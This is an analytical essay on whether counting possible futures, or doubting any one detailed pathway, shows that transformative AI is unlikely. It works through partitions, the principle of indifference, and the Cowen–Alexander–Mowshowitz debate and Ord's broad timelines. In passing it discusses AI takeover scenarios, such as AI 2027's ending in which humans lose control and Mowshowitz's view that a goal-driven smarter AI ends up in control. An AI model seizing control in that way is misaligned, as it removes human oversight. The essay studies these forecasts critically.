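# Counting scenarios as an argument that transformative AI is unlikely, and humility about any single pathway

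## The argument and the terms it uses

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Forecasters disagree by decades about when it will arrive, and some people doubt it will arrive at all. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists expected dates ranging from 2027 to 2047, taken from forecasting sites, models and surveys.

Most disputes over when transformative AI will arrive concern chips, algorithms, data and money. Some sceptics make two arguments that don't depend on any of these. The first is that the future could go in a great many ways, and only a few of them include transformative AI. The second is that any story of how it arrives has to get many details right, so nobody should be confident in such a story. Both arguments seem to support a low probability of transformative AI, and people often make them together.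 But they rest on different premises, so one can fail even if the other holds.

Much of the published debate is about AI catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, and only some of it is about transformative AI itself.

### How much change counts as transformative

The usual definition comes from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. There Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, described transformative AI roughly as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He added a more detailed version, under which any one of these is enough:

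- AI that could do all the work of human scientists in developing some other technology, which then drives a transition of that size.
- AI that can do, unaided and at about the cost of a human, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of world wages.
- Surveillance, autonomous weapons or other AI technology that drives such a transition itself.

Transformative AI need not have a humanlike mind. The term is looser than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a machine that can do any intellectual task a person can, and looser than superintelligence, which far exceeds people in nearly every domain. A system that only read papers, proposed hypotheses and designed experiments could qualify if it sped up science enough. Muehlhauser reported in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood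 it.

Other authors define transformative AI differently. *The Economics of p(doom)* defines it as AI that does every economically valuable task better than humans. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, uses the term for AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* grants that AI can be "transformative" in a weaker sense, as the internet was, which falls well short of an industrial revolution.

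These differences can change a count of scenarios. A world where AI does 60% of the jobs people had in 2016 and cannot do the rest meets Karnofsky's detailed definition but not the one that requires AI to do every valuable task. The same world would therefore be counted differently under each definition. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord lists forecasting different things under the same words as a common error.

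### Scenarios, pathways and partitions

A scenario is a description of one way the future could go, at some chosen level of detail. One short scenario, paraphrased from the online list *60+ Possible Futures*, is "World leaders agree on a cap on computing power, enforce it, and nobody builds AGI." Planners often write scenarios without attaching probabilities. CFG's *Advanced AI possible futures* recommends using them to test whether a policy works under a range of conditions.

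A pathway is a sequence of events leading to a given outcome. The best-known recent example is AI 2027, a month-by-month story that a group of forecasters published in 2025. In it, AI agents do more and more of the AI research, and in the grimmer of its two endings humans lose control. One outcome can have many pathways. Karnofsky said his view of transformative AI depended on this, since some of the pathways he had in mind do not involve copying most of what a human brain does.

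An outcome class is the set of all scenarios that share a feature, such as "transformative AI by 2040". AI 2027 belongs to that class, and so does a less dramatic scenario in which automated laboratories gradually speed up chemistry and materials science through the 2030s. The class is at least as probable as any scenario in it, because whenever that scenario happens, so does the outcome that defines the class.

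A partition divides the possible futures into scenarios that do not overlap and leave nothing out. The smallest useful partition consists of "transformative AI by the end of 2040" and "no transformative AI by the end of 2040". In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) distinguish three worlds by whether bottlenecks to innovation grow faster than innovations (stagnation), at the same pace (steady state) or more slowly (singularity). Exactly one of these must hold at any one time, although the world could move between them.

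The probabilities in a partition sum to 1. To get the probability of an outcome class, one adds up the probabilities of the scenarios in it:

P(transformative AI by 2040) = the sum of P(s) over every scenario s in which it arrives by 2040.

The sum works only if the list is a partition, and most lists are not. For example, *60+ Possible Futures* has separate entries for regulation making AI research unprofitable and for AGI needing more energy and resources than anyone can supply, but both could be true at once. Gaps are as serious a problem as overlaps. In *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, Dung makes this objection to a method that estimates the risk of catastrophe by listing the ways humanity might survive. A world with many superhuman AI systems, all still growing in power, may fit none of the listed survival scenarios, in which case the method can overestimate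 the risk.

### Whether, when, and how badly

A probability forecast needs a stated event and a date, because a claim like "AI will probably change everything" is hard to check. In 2016, Karnofsky was prepared to say there was "at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years", which can at least be compared with other people's estimates.

People often conflate whether transformative AI will come at all, whether it will come by a given date, and whether it will end badly, but a forecaster can answer each question very differently. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, are about as sceptical as anyone about the date in their title, under a strict definition that requires AI to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. Yet they think AGI is likely eventually and say they have staked their careers on it.

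In a later essay, *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky treats the questions separately. He first estimates when AI will be able to automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology, putting the chance at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. He then gives a conditional probability, the probability of one event assuming that another has happened. If such AI arrives this century, he thinks there is at least a 50% chance that humans soon stop being the main force in world events. Multiplying two thirds by one half gives a probability of at least one in three that both happen. This is not the probability of a bad outcome, since the possibilities he counts include a world run by digital people.

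Fisher and Severini call the question of whether AI will transform society "analytically prior" to the question of whether it will help or harm. This reflects the fact that a catastrophe caused by transformative AI cannot be more probable than transformative AI itself. Someone who puts the catastrophe at 90% must put transformative AI at 90% or higher, but someone who puts the catastrophe at 1% may think transformative AI almost certain or almost impossible. An argument that catastrophe is unlikely therefore does not establish how likely transformative AI is. The form of the argument can carry over, but whether it works has to be checked again for the new outcome.

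### The counting strand

Counting arguments have a general form, which *Counting arguments in AI safety* sets out: a space holds many more Xs than Ys, so without some strong reason to expect a Y, one should expect an X. For transformative AI the scenario-counting argument runs like this:

1. Many distinct futures are possible.
2. Most of them lack transformative AI.
3. No listed future deserves much more weight than another.
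4. So transformative AI is unlikely.

Suppose the list is a partition with n futures, k of which contain transformative AI. If the weights are exactly equal, the probability is k/n. The words "much more" leave some slack, and the conclusion is sensitive to how much. If no future is more than r times as probable as any other, the probability of transformative AI can be as high as

rk / (rk + n − k).

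With 100 futures and transformative AI in 5 of them, that ceiling is 5% when r is 1, just under 10% when r is 2, about 34% when r is 10, and above 50% when r is 20. So the conclusion follows from the premises if the weights are close to equal. But if some futures could be twenty times as likely as others, the count alone doesn't rule out a probability of transformative AI above 50%.

Critics mostly dispute the third premise. It usually rests on the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities get equal probability when we have no reason to favor any of them. Defenders can say that equal probabilities honestly reflect our ignorance. Critics reply that we know enough to favor some possibilities over others, or that equal weights are not neutral when the list itself is arbitrary.

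The second premise gets less attention than it should. Of the 73 entries in *60+ Possible Futures*, 22 describe futures without AGI and 51 describe futures with it. Weighting the entries equally would make AGI about 70% likely. That figure is not a serious estimate, and the compiler called the list just a brainstorm, but it shows that the claim "most futures lack it" depends on which list is used.

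### The humility strand

1. Every account of how transformative AI arrives is a detailed pathway.
2. No detailed pathway deserves high confidence.
3. So transformative AI is unlikely.

The second premise is the humility principle, which hardly anyone rejects, and the AI 2027 team doesn't either. Scott Alexander, a co-author, explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the team set the story around the lead author's single most likely year, that their median dates were later, and that readers might treat it as something like an 80th-percentile fast case. Max Harms noted in MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* that adding a war or a surprise tariff to any such story would make it more like real history, which is full of surprises, but also less probable, because that particular surprise will probably not happen.

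The dispute is over the first premise. Some forecasters claim to know something about whether or when transformative AI will arrive without knowing how. Fisher and Severini trace this approach to the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge, who held in 1983 that we could be more confident that a technological singularity was coming than about what process would produce it. The "semi-informative priors" report that Karnofsky summarises takes a more modest version of this approach. It specifies no pathway and uses only how long people have tried to build AGI, how much effort they have put in, and their lack of success by 2021. Its best guesses for the probability of AGI are 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100.

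A defender of the premise can answer that such forecasts rest on unstated assumptions. According to Fisher and Severini, anyone who thinks AGI is near has to believe that non-biological intelligence is feasible and recognisable, that the historical process stays much the same over the long run, and that technology keeps growing exponentially. Whether a forecaster needs all of these assumptions is debatable.

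The conclusion also assumes that the total probability across the separate pathways is still low, which the numbered premises do not state. Critics who fully accept the humility principle usually object to this assumption.

### Who argues this way, and who objects

The best-known statement of humility about any single pathway comes from the economist Tyler Cowen, who called all specific scenarios "pretty unlikely" in Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023). He was writing about existential risk, and he expects AI to be transformational. Richard Hanania's *AI Doomerism as Science Fiction*, also about catastrophe, combines eight separate reasons for doubt into an 88% chance that the pessimists are wrong. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders addressed transformative AI itself, and got their low figure by multiplying the probabilities of required steps,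 events without which the outcome cannot occur. The Gradient's essay collects the hurdles between current AI and accelerating economic growth.

In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander replies to Cowen, using an approaching alien starship to mock the idea that one bad outcome among a hundred must have a 1% chance. His version is one of the plainest statements of the counting strand, but it is his guess at what Cowen meant. Jeff Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who objects to the way people multiply long chains of stages. Ord accepts the call for humility but draws a different lesson from it. He gives a median of 2038 for transformative AI, with an 80% interval from 3 years to 100, and warns against treating "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual.

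Pessimists also argue by counting scenarios. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Nate Soares, writing as So8res (2022), holds that most possible outcomes end in ruin and only a narrow range in survival. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope object to pessimists' counting arguments in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They reject the inference that an outcome is "likely" because "more" cases lead to it, and point out that the principle of indifference applies to coins and dice only because people design them to behave that way.

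## Humility about a single pathway

Nobody should give a high probability to one detailed story about the future, and the reason is arithmetic. For any two events A and B,

P(A and B) ≤ P(A),

since A happens every time both happen. Adding a detail to a story can therefore never make it more probable. If the detail was already certain given the rest of the story, the probability stays the same, and otherwise it falls. The losses mount quickly. Suppose a story has twelve details, each 80% likely, and suppose they are independent, meaning that the truth of one has no bearing on the others. The chance that all twelve hold is 0.8 to the twelfth power, or about 7%. A forecaster can think that each detail will probably come true and still bet heavily against the story.

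The details of a story are rarely independent. Cheaper chips make bigger models more likely, bigger models attract investment, and investment pays for more chips. The probability of such a story is the product of each detail's probability given that all the earlier ones came true. If a story has twelve details, the first is 80% likely, and each later one is 95% likely given those before it, the whole story has a 46% chance. The humility principle is therefore only a rule of thumb. It works best for stories full of dates, names and sums of money, because few of those details follow from what came before.

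### The likeliest story and the middle date

AI 2027 is full of such details, and its authors knew it. Max Harms, writing for the research institute MIRI, describes their method as repeatedly imagining the most plausible next step. He compares it to planning a renovation by assuming that every stage will go normally, when in practice some stage doesn't and the job runs late. Harms expects similar delays with AI, since a superpower might invade its neighbour, a crucial chief executive might turn out to be a criminal, or Congress might pass sweeping restrictions. A lucky breakthrough in hardware could speed things up, but he thinks bad luck can add much more time than good luck can save. He concludes that in the most likely single story humans lose control around the end of 2027, while in the median story this happens in about 2030 or 2031.

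The most likely story and the median date can be years apart, as a made-up project shows. Say the project has 24 monthly steps, and each step has a 90% chance of going to plan and a 10% chance of taking six months longer. The story in which nothing goes wrong has a probability of 0.9 to the 24th power, or about 8%. A story in which only step seven goes wrong has a probability of about 0.9%. The smooth story is therefore nine times as likely as any story with one particular delay, and the gap is even larger for any particular story with several delays. But there are 24 ways to have one delay and 276 ways to have two, and all the stories with delays have a combined probability of about 92%. Someone who published the smooth plan would have picked the most likely single story, but the median finish is a year later than that plan.

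The project also gets finished in every one of these stories. Each of them is improbable, and the finish is certain. (AI is less tidy than this, since some of the surprises on Harms's list, such as firm regulation or the collapse of civilisation, could stop transformative AI altogether.)

In actual forecasts, too, the most likely year can come before the median. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of AI 2027, forecasts when an AI system will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Toby Ord reports in an essay for Forethought that Kokotajlo's most likely year is 2028, but that he gives only a 27% chance of it happening by then, and his median is 2030. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, forecasts when AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, which is a lower bar. His most likely scenario has this happening in 2031, but his median is 2034.

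Harms and Ord both worry about what people will conclude when 2027 ends without the events in the scenario. Harms expects readers to say in hindsight that the scenario moved too fast, and wishes its authors had predicted this reaction more prominently. Ord fears that critics will dismiss a whole community because so many media outlets reported an illustrative scenario as a precise prediction.

If one story fails, the overall probability of transformative AI should usually change very little. Suppose a forecaster gave transformative AI an 80% chance, with 5 of those percentage points coming from one story. If that story fails and the forecaster learns nothing else, the total falls to 75/95, or about 79%. It should fall further if the story failed for a reason that also affects the others, such as AI research turning out to be much harder to automate than expected. The forecaster would then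 be responding to that reason, which would matter even if nobody had written the story.

### Adding up the pathways

Two pathways are exclusive if they cannot both happen, and the probabilities of exclusive pathways add. If there were 200 exclusive pathways to transformative AI, each with a probability of 0.4%, the probability that one of them happens would be 80%. A person could therefore consider every pathway far-fetched and still think transformative AI is likely.

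When pathways can happen together, the sum of their probabilities is only an upper limit on the chance that at least one happens. For example, AI could speed up drug discovery in one country while robots took over most factory work in another, and adding the two probabilities would count the worlds with both twice. If the 200 pathways were independent, the chance that at least one happened would be 1 − 0.996^200, or about 55%. If they nearly always happened together or not at all, the chance could be barely above 0.4%.

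Pathways to transformative AI that look different may all depend on the same thing, such as a steady supply of advanced chips or a way for AI to keep learning on the job. If every pathway needs some event that has a 20% chance of happening, the probability of transformative AI cannot exceed 20%, however many pathways there are. That would be a good reason for low odds, but a sceptic would have to defend the 20% with evidence about chips or learning, because humility about each pathway would add nothing to the argument.

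Suppose humility means giving no single pathway more than 10%, and the pathways are mutually exclusive. If three pathways lead to transformative AI, its total probability is at most 30%. If nine do, the total can be as high as 90%. The same cap applies to futures without transformative AI, because those futures need pathways too. For example, scaling may stop working, investors may lose patience, governments may agree on a ban, or a war may destroy the chip factories. If only three pathways lead to transformative AI, the futures without it must total at least 70%, which requires at least seven distinct pathways under the cap.

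In general, let c be the cap, m the number of pathways to transformative AI and l the number of pathways without it. Then the probability P of transformative AI must satisfy

1 − lc ≤ P ≤ mc,

and of course P must also lie between 0 and 1. With a 10% cap, the result depends heavily on the two counts:

| Pathways to transformative AI | Pathways without it | Allowed probability of transformative AI |
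|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0% to 30% |
| 9 | 20 | 0% to 90% |
| 9 | 4 | 60% to 90% |
| 20 | 20 | 0% to 100% |

In the third row, humility raises the probability of transformative AI. Anyone who can think of only four ways for it not to arrive, and puts at most 10% on each, has to put at least 60% on its arrival. So the principle gives low odds only when combined with the premise that few pathways lead to transformative AI and enough lead elsewhere.

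The premise that no single pathway deserves more than a certain probability is hard to state, let alone defend, because the number of pathways depends on how finely one describes them. "AI automates AI research" is one pathway. Splitting it by which company gets there first, in which year and under which president turns it into hundreds, each with a tiny probability, but leaves the total probability unchanged. A 10% cap may be far too high for a story as detailed as AI 2027 and far too low for a claim as broad as "AI takes over most research work by 2050". Anyone who proposes a cap therefore has to say what level of detail it applies to and use the same level for both outcomes.

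People tend to break this rule without noticing. They describe the arrival of transformative AI as a chain of events but its absence in a phrase, such as "things carry on roughly as they are". The chain looks fragile by comparison because it is a single pathway, while the phrase covers a whole class of outcomes. A fairer comparison would spell out how things carry on. In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander gives several ways his dates could prove too early. Progress could slow near the top of the human range, where there is less training data. AI could fail to learn continuously, or the shortage of computing power he expects around 2028 could be worse than he thinks. Each of these is also a detailed claim about the future and calls for the same modesty as the scenarios it would replace.

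Adding up the chances of many scenarios can also support optimism. Alexander, who worries that AI might wipe out humanity, says he can also think of many stories in which people keep AI under control, and that a misaligned AI (one with goals its makers did not intend) would have to survive all of them. This argument also doesn't require any single story to be likely, though it is about catastrophe rather than whether transformative AI arrives.

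### Cowen's radical agnosticism

Tyler Cowen's March 2023 essay on the blog Marginal Revolution is the usual reference for humility about specific scenarios, though people often remember it as more dismissive of AI than it is. Cowen writes that most living Americans have spent their whole lives with American dominance and relative physical safety, and without truly radical technological change. He thinks AI is about to bring such change and that hardly anyone is ready for it. He expects panic, disorientation and great changes of fortune, but he also expects the good to considerably outweigh the bad.

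Cowen doubts that anyone can predict what transformative AI would lead to. He argues that when fire, the printing press and fossil fuels were new, nobody had any real idea of the changes they would bring. Printing helped enable the scientific and industrial revolutions, but it also spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler and, Cowen suggests, contributed to the Wars of Religion. He thinks people can predict the short-term effects of such technologies imperfectly, but no one is good at predicting even the medium term. So when someone predicts a high risk of human extinction from AI, Cowen declines to argue on their terms. He recommends "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario, including extinction, as a distant possibility.

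He also suggests why people talk themselves into pessimism: destroying is easier than creating, and also easier to describe. Someone who reasons about the future from scratch will struggle to see how a working society would hang together, but can make the case for ruin in one word, "boom". On this view, the longer people reason this way, the gloomier they become, whether or not the danger is real.

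None of this makes transformative AI improbable, and Cowen does not say that it does. He writes that there is "no 'ongoing stasis' option on the table". He thinks the old calm will end anyway, so we should ask whether people will get something in return for the disruption. A sceptic who uses his line about specific scenarios to argue that the world will stay much the same is contradicting this part of his essay.

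### The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy

Alexander answered within days in a post on Astral Codex Ten, accusing Cowen of the "Safe Uncertainty Fallacy", which is roughly the argument that we have no idea how this will go, therefore it will be fine. He thinks people had been making the same mistake for years about when AI would arrive, saying that nobody could know the date and then behaving as if it must be far off. Alexander points out that if someone has no idea when a thing will happen, "sometimes the answer turns out to be 'soon'". Not knowing when transformative AI will arrive is a reason to spread probability over many dates, including early ones.

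Alexander had trouble finding a strong version of Cowen's argument, so he tried several readings. One appeals to how rarely anything has wiped out humanity, and another treats extinction as one item on a long list of possibilities. A third is that a risk should be treated as zero until someone proves it. Alexander counters this one with an example from early 2020, when, by his account, doctors found no studies on whether the new coronavirus spread between people and told the public there was "no evidence" that it did, though there was no evidence against it either. He argues that when there is no proof either way, people have to make a best guess and act on it.

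Alexander also presses Cowen to say what probability he means by "distant possibility". It might be 33%, which was Alexander's own estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction, or the 5 to 10% he attributes to the median AI researcher, or 1%. He says that total uncertainty about a yes-or-no statement calls for 50%, and that any other figure needs an argument. The 50% rule cannot hold in general, because "transformative AI before 2030", "transformative AI in the 2030s" and "neither" would then each get 50%, for a total of 150%. But even without that rule, it is fair to ask someone who moves from "I don't know" to "it's unlikely" where the added information came from.

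In his reply to Cowen's essay, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz questions what counts as a "specific" scenario. Cowen says nobody could have foreseen the effects of fire. Mowshowitz replies that someone could have predicted that humans would harness more of nature, multiply, and come to dominate the Earth. That prediction gives no dates, names or mechanisms, and it was not unlikely just because people could imagine many other futures. Similarly, an observer early in the industrial revolution could have predicted that the countries that mastered industry would soon dominate the rest. Mowshowitz thinks his own worry about AI is of this kind. If people build something that is smarter and faster than they are and can copy itself, and someone gives it a goal, he expects it to end up in control. He thinks one can see this while rejecting most of the detailed stories about how it would happen.

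He chose his examples knowing how things turned out, which weakens them. It is easy in hindsight to find a broad prediction that came true, but harder to say which broad predictions deserved belief at the time, and plenty of them failed. The examples do show that a claim can be both broad and informative, so Cowen's remark about specific scenarios does not cover everything his opponents say, but they don't show whether this particular broad claim is right. Mowshowitz also holds that most futures shaped by such an AI would be bad by his values, which is a claim about the whole space of outcomes and needs its own support.

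Mowshowitz also objects to how Cowen treats the choice ahead. Cowen imagines a critic asking whether he would board a plane with radical uncertainty about whether it could land, and answers that the calm is ending whatever anyone does. Mowshowitz says he would not board, and that if everyone had to fly eventually, he would work on building a safer plane. They disagree about whether people can still influence the outcome, and agnosticism about scenarios cannot settle that question.

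### What can be said for Cowen

Alexander's two-line summary is unfair in one respect, because Cowen never infers that AI will be fine from the fact that nobody can predict it. His case for going ahead has other premises: that the calm will end anyway, that more intelligence brings large benefits and helps with other dangers, that China would otherwise take the lead, and that no international agreement is available. Mowshowitz rejects most of these premises, but together they support going ahead better than uncertainty alone could. Cowen also supports work on making AI safe and has funded some of it through his grant programme, Emergent Ventures.

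The most interesting part of the essay is its diagnosis of pessimism, which Alexander's three readings leave out. If Cowen is right that long reasoning about an unfamiliar future drifts towards disaster whether or not disaster is coming, then the fact that clever people have reasoned their way to pessimism is weak evidence for it, just as a high reading from a thermometer that always reads high is weak evidence of a fever. This criticism of the evidence doesn't depend on counting scenarios, but it also doesn't show that disaster is unlikely. Someone who rejects the pessimists' arguments still needs a starting estimate, and Cowen gives none beyond "distant".

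*Wizards and prophets of AI*, a draft essay from the Progress Forum, describes the deepest disagreement about AI risk as one between "prophets" and "wizards." Prophets think the danger follows almost directly from the nature of intelligence, because whatever is most intelligent ends up in control. Wizards think AI involves Knightian uncertainty, meaning that nobody can put meaningful probabilities on the outcomes. If the wizards are right, Alexander is mistaken to demand a number, since any figure would be invented.

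A more philosophical defence starts from David Hume, who held that people learn about cause and effect from experience, not by reasoning alone. Nobody has experience of an AI far more capable than people. Hume also wrote history as the product of many circumstances, and on that view a blacksmith in 1450 could not have foreseen the semiconductor, however carefully he reasoned. A defender can conclude that everyone should be less certain about their forecasts, and can add that there is still plenty to do, such as running experiments on existing systems and preparing for several cases. This version avoids the objection that the view treats uncertainty as safety.

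An appeal to uncertainty does not support low odds of transformative AI. Greater uncertainty lowers a forecast of 95% but raises a forecast of 1%. Someone who thinks the evidence is too poor to support confident predictions of transformative AI should also find it too poor to support confident denials. Knightian uncertainty doesn't help the sceptic either, since someone who thinks no probability is meaningful cannot call the probability low.

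Cowen's later statements fit this reading. In August 2026 he wrote in The Free Press that when a friend asked what could stop or significantly slow the advance of AI, he answered, "Not much." He saw a clear path for further progress. He thought some of the big AI companies might go bankrupt, as companies did when the dot-com bubble burst, but that the foundation on which people build the models would keep growing. He expected the exact speed to vary with economic and political circumstances. This forecast is confident about the general outcome and modest about the details. It can be consistent with the 2023 essay if continued progress counts as the short term, or as too broad to be a "specific scenario".

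It is less clear how large a change Cowen expects. According to New Savanna's *Tyler Cowen has thrown in the towel* (2026), his March 2026 monograph has "the Pending AI Revolution" in its title. A keynote he gave that year was more restrained. As New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026) describes it, he expects AI to change jobs and status radically without mass unemployment, but to raise economic growth only from about 2% to about 2.5% because of human bottlenecks. After fifty years, the faster rate would leave an economy about 28% larger than the slower one. That is a large gain, but the rise in growth is far smaller than the one that came with the industrial revolution. So Cowen may well doubt transformative AI in the strict sense. If so, his reason is a claim about bottlenecks that people can check against evidence, and it has little to do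 with how many futures one can imagine.

The columnist Matthew Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, writes that Cowen has also been challenging people who predict disaster to make predictions one could invest in. Yglesias replies that the investment advice he has had from people worried about AI safety was mostly bullish, and that "buy Nvidia" paid off well. The exchange suggests that markets are a better test of some claims than of others. Someone who expects AI to become enormously powerful can buy shares in chip makers and be right about AI's power for years before anyone finds out whether it is dangerous.

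### What a humble forecast looks like

Ord's "Broad Timelines" (Forethought, March 2026) expresses the uncertainty that Cowen points to as a forecast. Ord argues that people should adopt a wide spread of dates instead of asking whether timelines are short or long.

Ord's main reason is that informed people disagree. Early in 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything in 2026 or 2027, and thought it almost certain by 2030. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, had a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Ord says that to adopt a narrow range of dates, you would have to think it very unlikely that the people who disagree with you see things more clearly than you do, even though among equals that happens about half the time. These people also come from different fields and know different things,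 and no one person is well placed to judge everything they know.

Many experts are also unsure themselves. Kokotajlo has a reputation for expecting AI very soon, yet his 80% interval, the range that leaves a 10% chance on either side, runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord's breakdown of the forecast by American presidential term gives 28% to the current term, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after that and 24% to everything later. A government that planned only for the most likely term would be planning for something that Kokotajlo thinks will probably not happen. Large surveys show even more spread. When researchers asked thousands of AI scientists in 2022 and 2023 when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, the combined answers had 80% intervals stretching from years to centuries.

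Ord's forecast is broader than Kokotajlo's, with a median of 2038 and an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years. He puts the chance that transformative AI arrives within five years at about one in five. If the interval leaves 10% at each end, he also gives about a 90% chance that it arrives within a century. So Ord, who takes humility very seriously, thinks transformative AI is likely but is very uncertain about the year.

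Ord expects some government ministers to take such a wide range as permission to believe whatever is convenient. He compares them to a mayor who hears that the nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year. The experts find it credible that the volcano will stay quiet, so the mayor carries on as if it will. Ord objects that the mayor has treated one plausible outcome as settled because it was plausible. The two outcomes call for different preparations, and a sensible town makes both. Waiting for the experts to agree is no better, because the uncertainty about AI will probably last until there is only time for a hurried response.

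Ord developed the volcano example in an interview recorded in July 2026, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*. If the eruption may come within a year, the town needs an evacuation plan, because it has no time to build defences. If it may be ten years away, the town should also start on earthworks to divert the lava. Applied to AI, this means hedging against an early arrival while also starting projects that take years to produce results. Ord reckons that a book which needs five years to have an effect keeps about 80% of its value, because his forecast gives a one in five chance that transformative AI arrives first.

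In the interview, Ord also explains why his range is so wide. In support of later dates, he says that AI keeps mastering one benchmark after another, but nobody knows whether one more layer of ability remains or ten. Companies also cannot keep increasing their spending on computing as fast as they have in recent years, and the training methods behind the big gains in mathematics and coding depend on answers that a computer can check, which most work does not offer. Yet he cannot rule out that transformative AI will arrive in nine months, or even that it already exists in secret, though he thinks that unlikely. He believes governments give too little weight to the early dates and many of his own colleagues give them too much.

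Some readers think Ord's approach underuses the evidence. One commenter on the essay agreed that forecasts should be broad but put a 25% chance on the full automation of AI research within two and a half years and 50% within five. That milestone is different from Ord's and probably earlier. The commenter thought there were good arguments for these dates, though not clear-cut or easy to convey, and said that deferring to other experts would not change the estimate much. The commenter also thought most people should concentrate on short timelines anyway, because scenarios in which AI arrives early are riskier and easier to plan for.

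The disagreement is about how much weight someone who has studied the arguments should give to other people's opinions. Suppose you think an event has a 50% chance of happening within five years, and an equally informed colleague says 10%. Weighting the two views equally gives 30%, while giving your colleague's view only a fifth of the weight gives 42%. Ord would ask why your view should count for more when your colleague feels just as sure. His critics can answer that some people have looked harder at the evidence, and that averaging over everyone loses what they found. Neither rule works in every case. Equal weight makes sense when you have no independent reason, such as a good forecasting record, to trust one side more.

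In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander mostly follows the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, but prefers the later dates of one of its members, Eli Lifland, to Kokotajlo's. His reasons are that he tends to agree with Lifland in conversation, cannot fully follow the argument for the earlier dates, and is partly deferring to outside opinion out of what he calls cowardice. He also gives a 25% chance that AGI comes after 2045, in part because some smart people think AI will develop like any normal technology.

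Others complain that Ord's target is too vague for the forecast's width to mean much. His essay's examples of a civilisational change include AI that could take over the world, AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, and AI that has doubled the pace of technological progress. Critics pointed out that these could arrive years apart. Ord agrees, but replies that a crisp milestone, such as AI able to do 99% of the jobs people now do remotely, would make the forecast depend on how hard the last 1% is, and would still not settle when the changes that matter arrive. Part of the spread in his dates therefore comes from the definition and would remain even with better evidence about AI.

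## Counting scenarios as if they were equally likely

Humility about any single pathway is a reason to limit the probability we assign to each scenario, but it doesn't determine how likely transformative AI is overall. To get an overall probability by counting scenarios, we have to assume that all the scenarios on the list are about equally likely.

Suppose a list has m scenarios with transformative AI, with an average probability of a, and n scenarios without it, with an average probability of b. If the list is a partition, then

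odds of transformative AI = (m/n) × (a/b).

The count gives only the first factor. The probability is m/(m + n) only if the second factor equals 1, which people usually ensure by treating all the scenarios as equally likely.

The two factors also both depend on how finely the scenarios are divided. If someone splits every transformative scenario in two, m doubles and a halves, so the odds stay the same. They should, because the split adds no information about the world. But if the counter then resets a/b to 1, the odds double even though only the list has changed.

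### The principle of indifference

People who weight scenarios equally usually appeal to the principle of indifference. According to the philosopher van Fraassen in *Indifference*, Leibniz wrote in 1678 that equally possible cases have equal probability, and he thought metaphysics could prove it. When John Maynard Keynes named the principle in 1921, he warned that it could lead to contradictions.

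Treating outcomes as equally likely works well for dice. A die has six faces, three of them even, so the chance of an even number is 1/2. Norton, in *Problems for Probability*, explains that this works because dice are near-perfect cubes and people roll them hard, so the mechanics favour no face. The principle of indifference requires only that we have no reason to favour any outcome, whatever the mechanics, so people can apply it to the stock market or to life on distant planets. Even with dice, the result depends on what one counts. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* points out that if every orientation in space were equally likely, dice would come to rest on their corners.

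Keynes's simplest counterexample illustrates the fault in Alexander's 50% rule. If nobody has seen a book's cover, "red" and "not red" each get a probability of 1/2, but so do "black" and "not black". Red and black then add up to 1, which leaves no probability for blue.

Keynes tried to repair the principle by restricting it to cases where we don't know that any of the alternatives splits into others of the same form. "Not red" splits into black, blue and so on, so we can't use the principle to treat it as equally likely as "red". The restriction is appealing because it prevents mistakes such as assigning equal probabilities to no heads, one head and two heads when two coins are tossed. One head can happen in two ways, so the correct probabilities are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4.

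Norton replies that these probabilities come from the tosses being fair and independent. If the coins were instead in a collector's display case, "one head" would be close to certain, because the collector would probably want to show both sides. Many quantities also have no smallest parts. For example, one can divide the range of visible colours into narrower bands indefinitely.

This problem can also arise when the possibilities are finite, as they are in a list of AI futures. Norton shows this with a diamond-shaped board of 13 squares, in rows of 1, 3, 5, 3 and 1. Somebody has picked one square. If each row is equally likely, the top and bottom squares get 1/5 each, so the middle column, which contains both, gets at least 2/5. If each column is equally likely, the middle column gets 1/5. The board looks the same after a quarter turn, so there is no reason to prefer rows to columns. Keynes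 could answer that we should count the squares, because they are the smallest units. That would resolve the conflict for the board, but nobody has identified the smallest units of AI futures.

In an early review of Keynes's book, Ramsey (1922) doubted that Keynes's conditions had rescued the principle of indifference. Keynes himself thought the principle applied to few cases. As Broad (1922) summarised his view, equally probable alternatives that cover every case exist in games of chance and in problems about drawing balls from bags, but in few other places.

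### A cube factory and a growing economy

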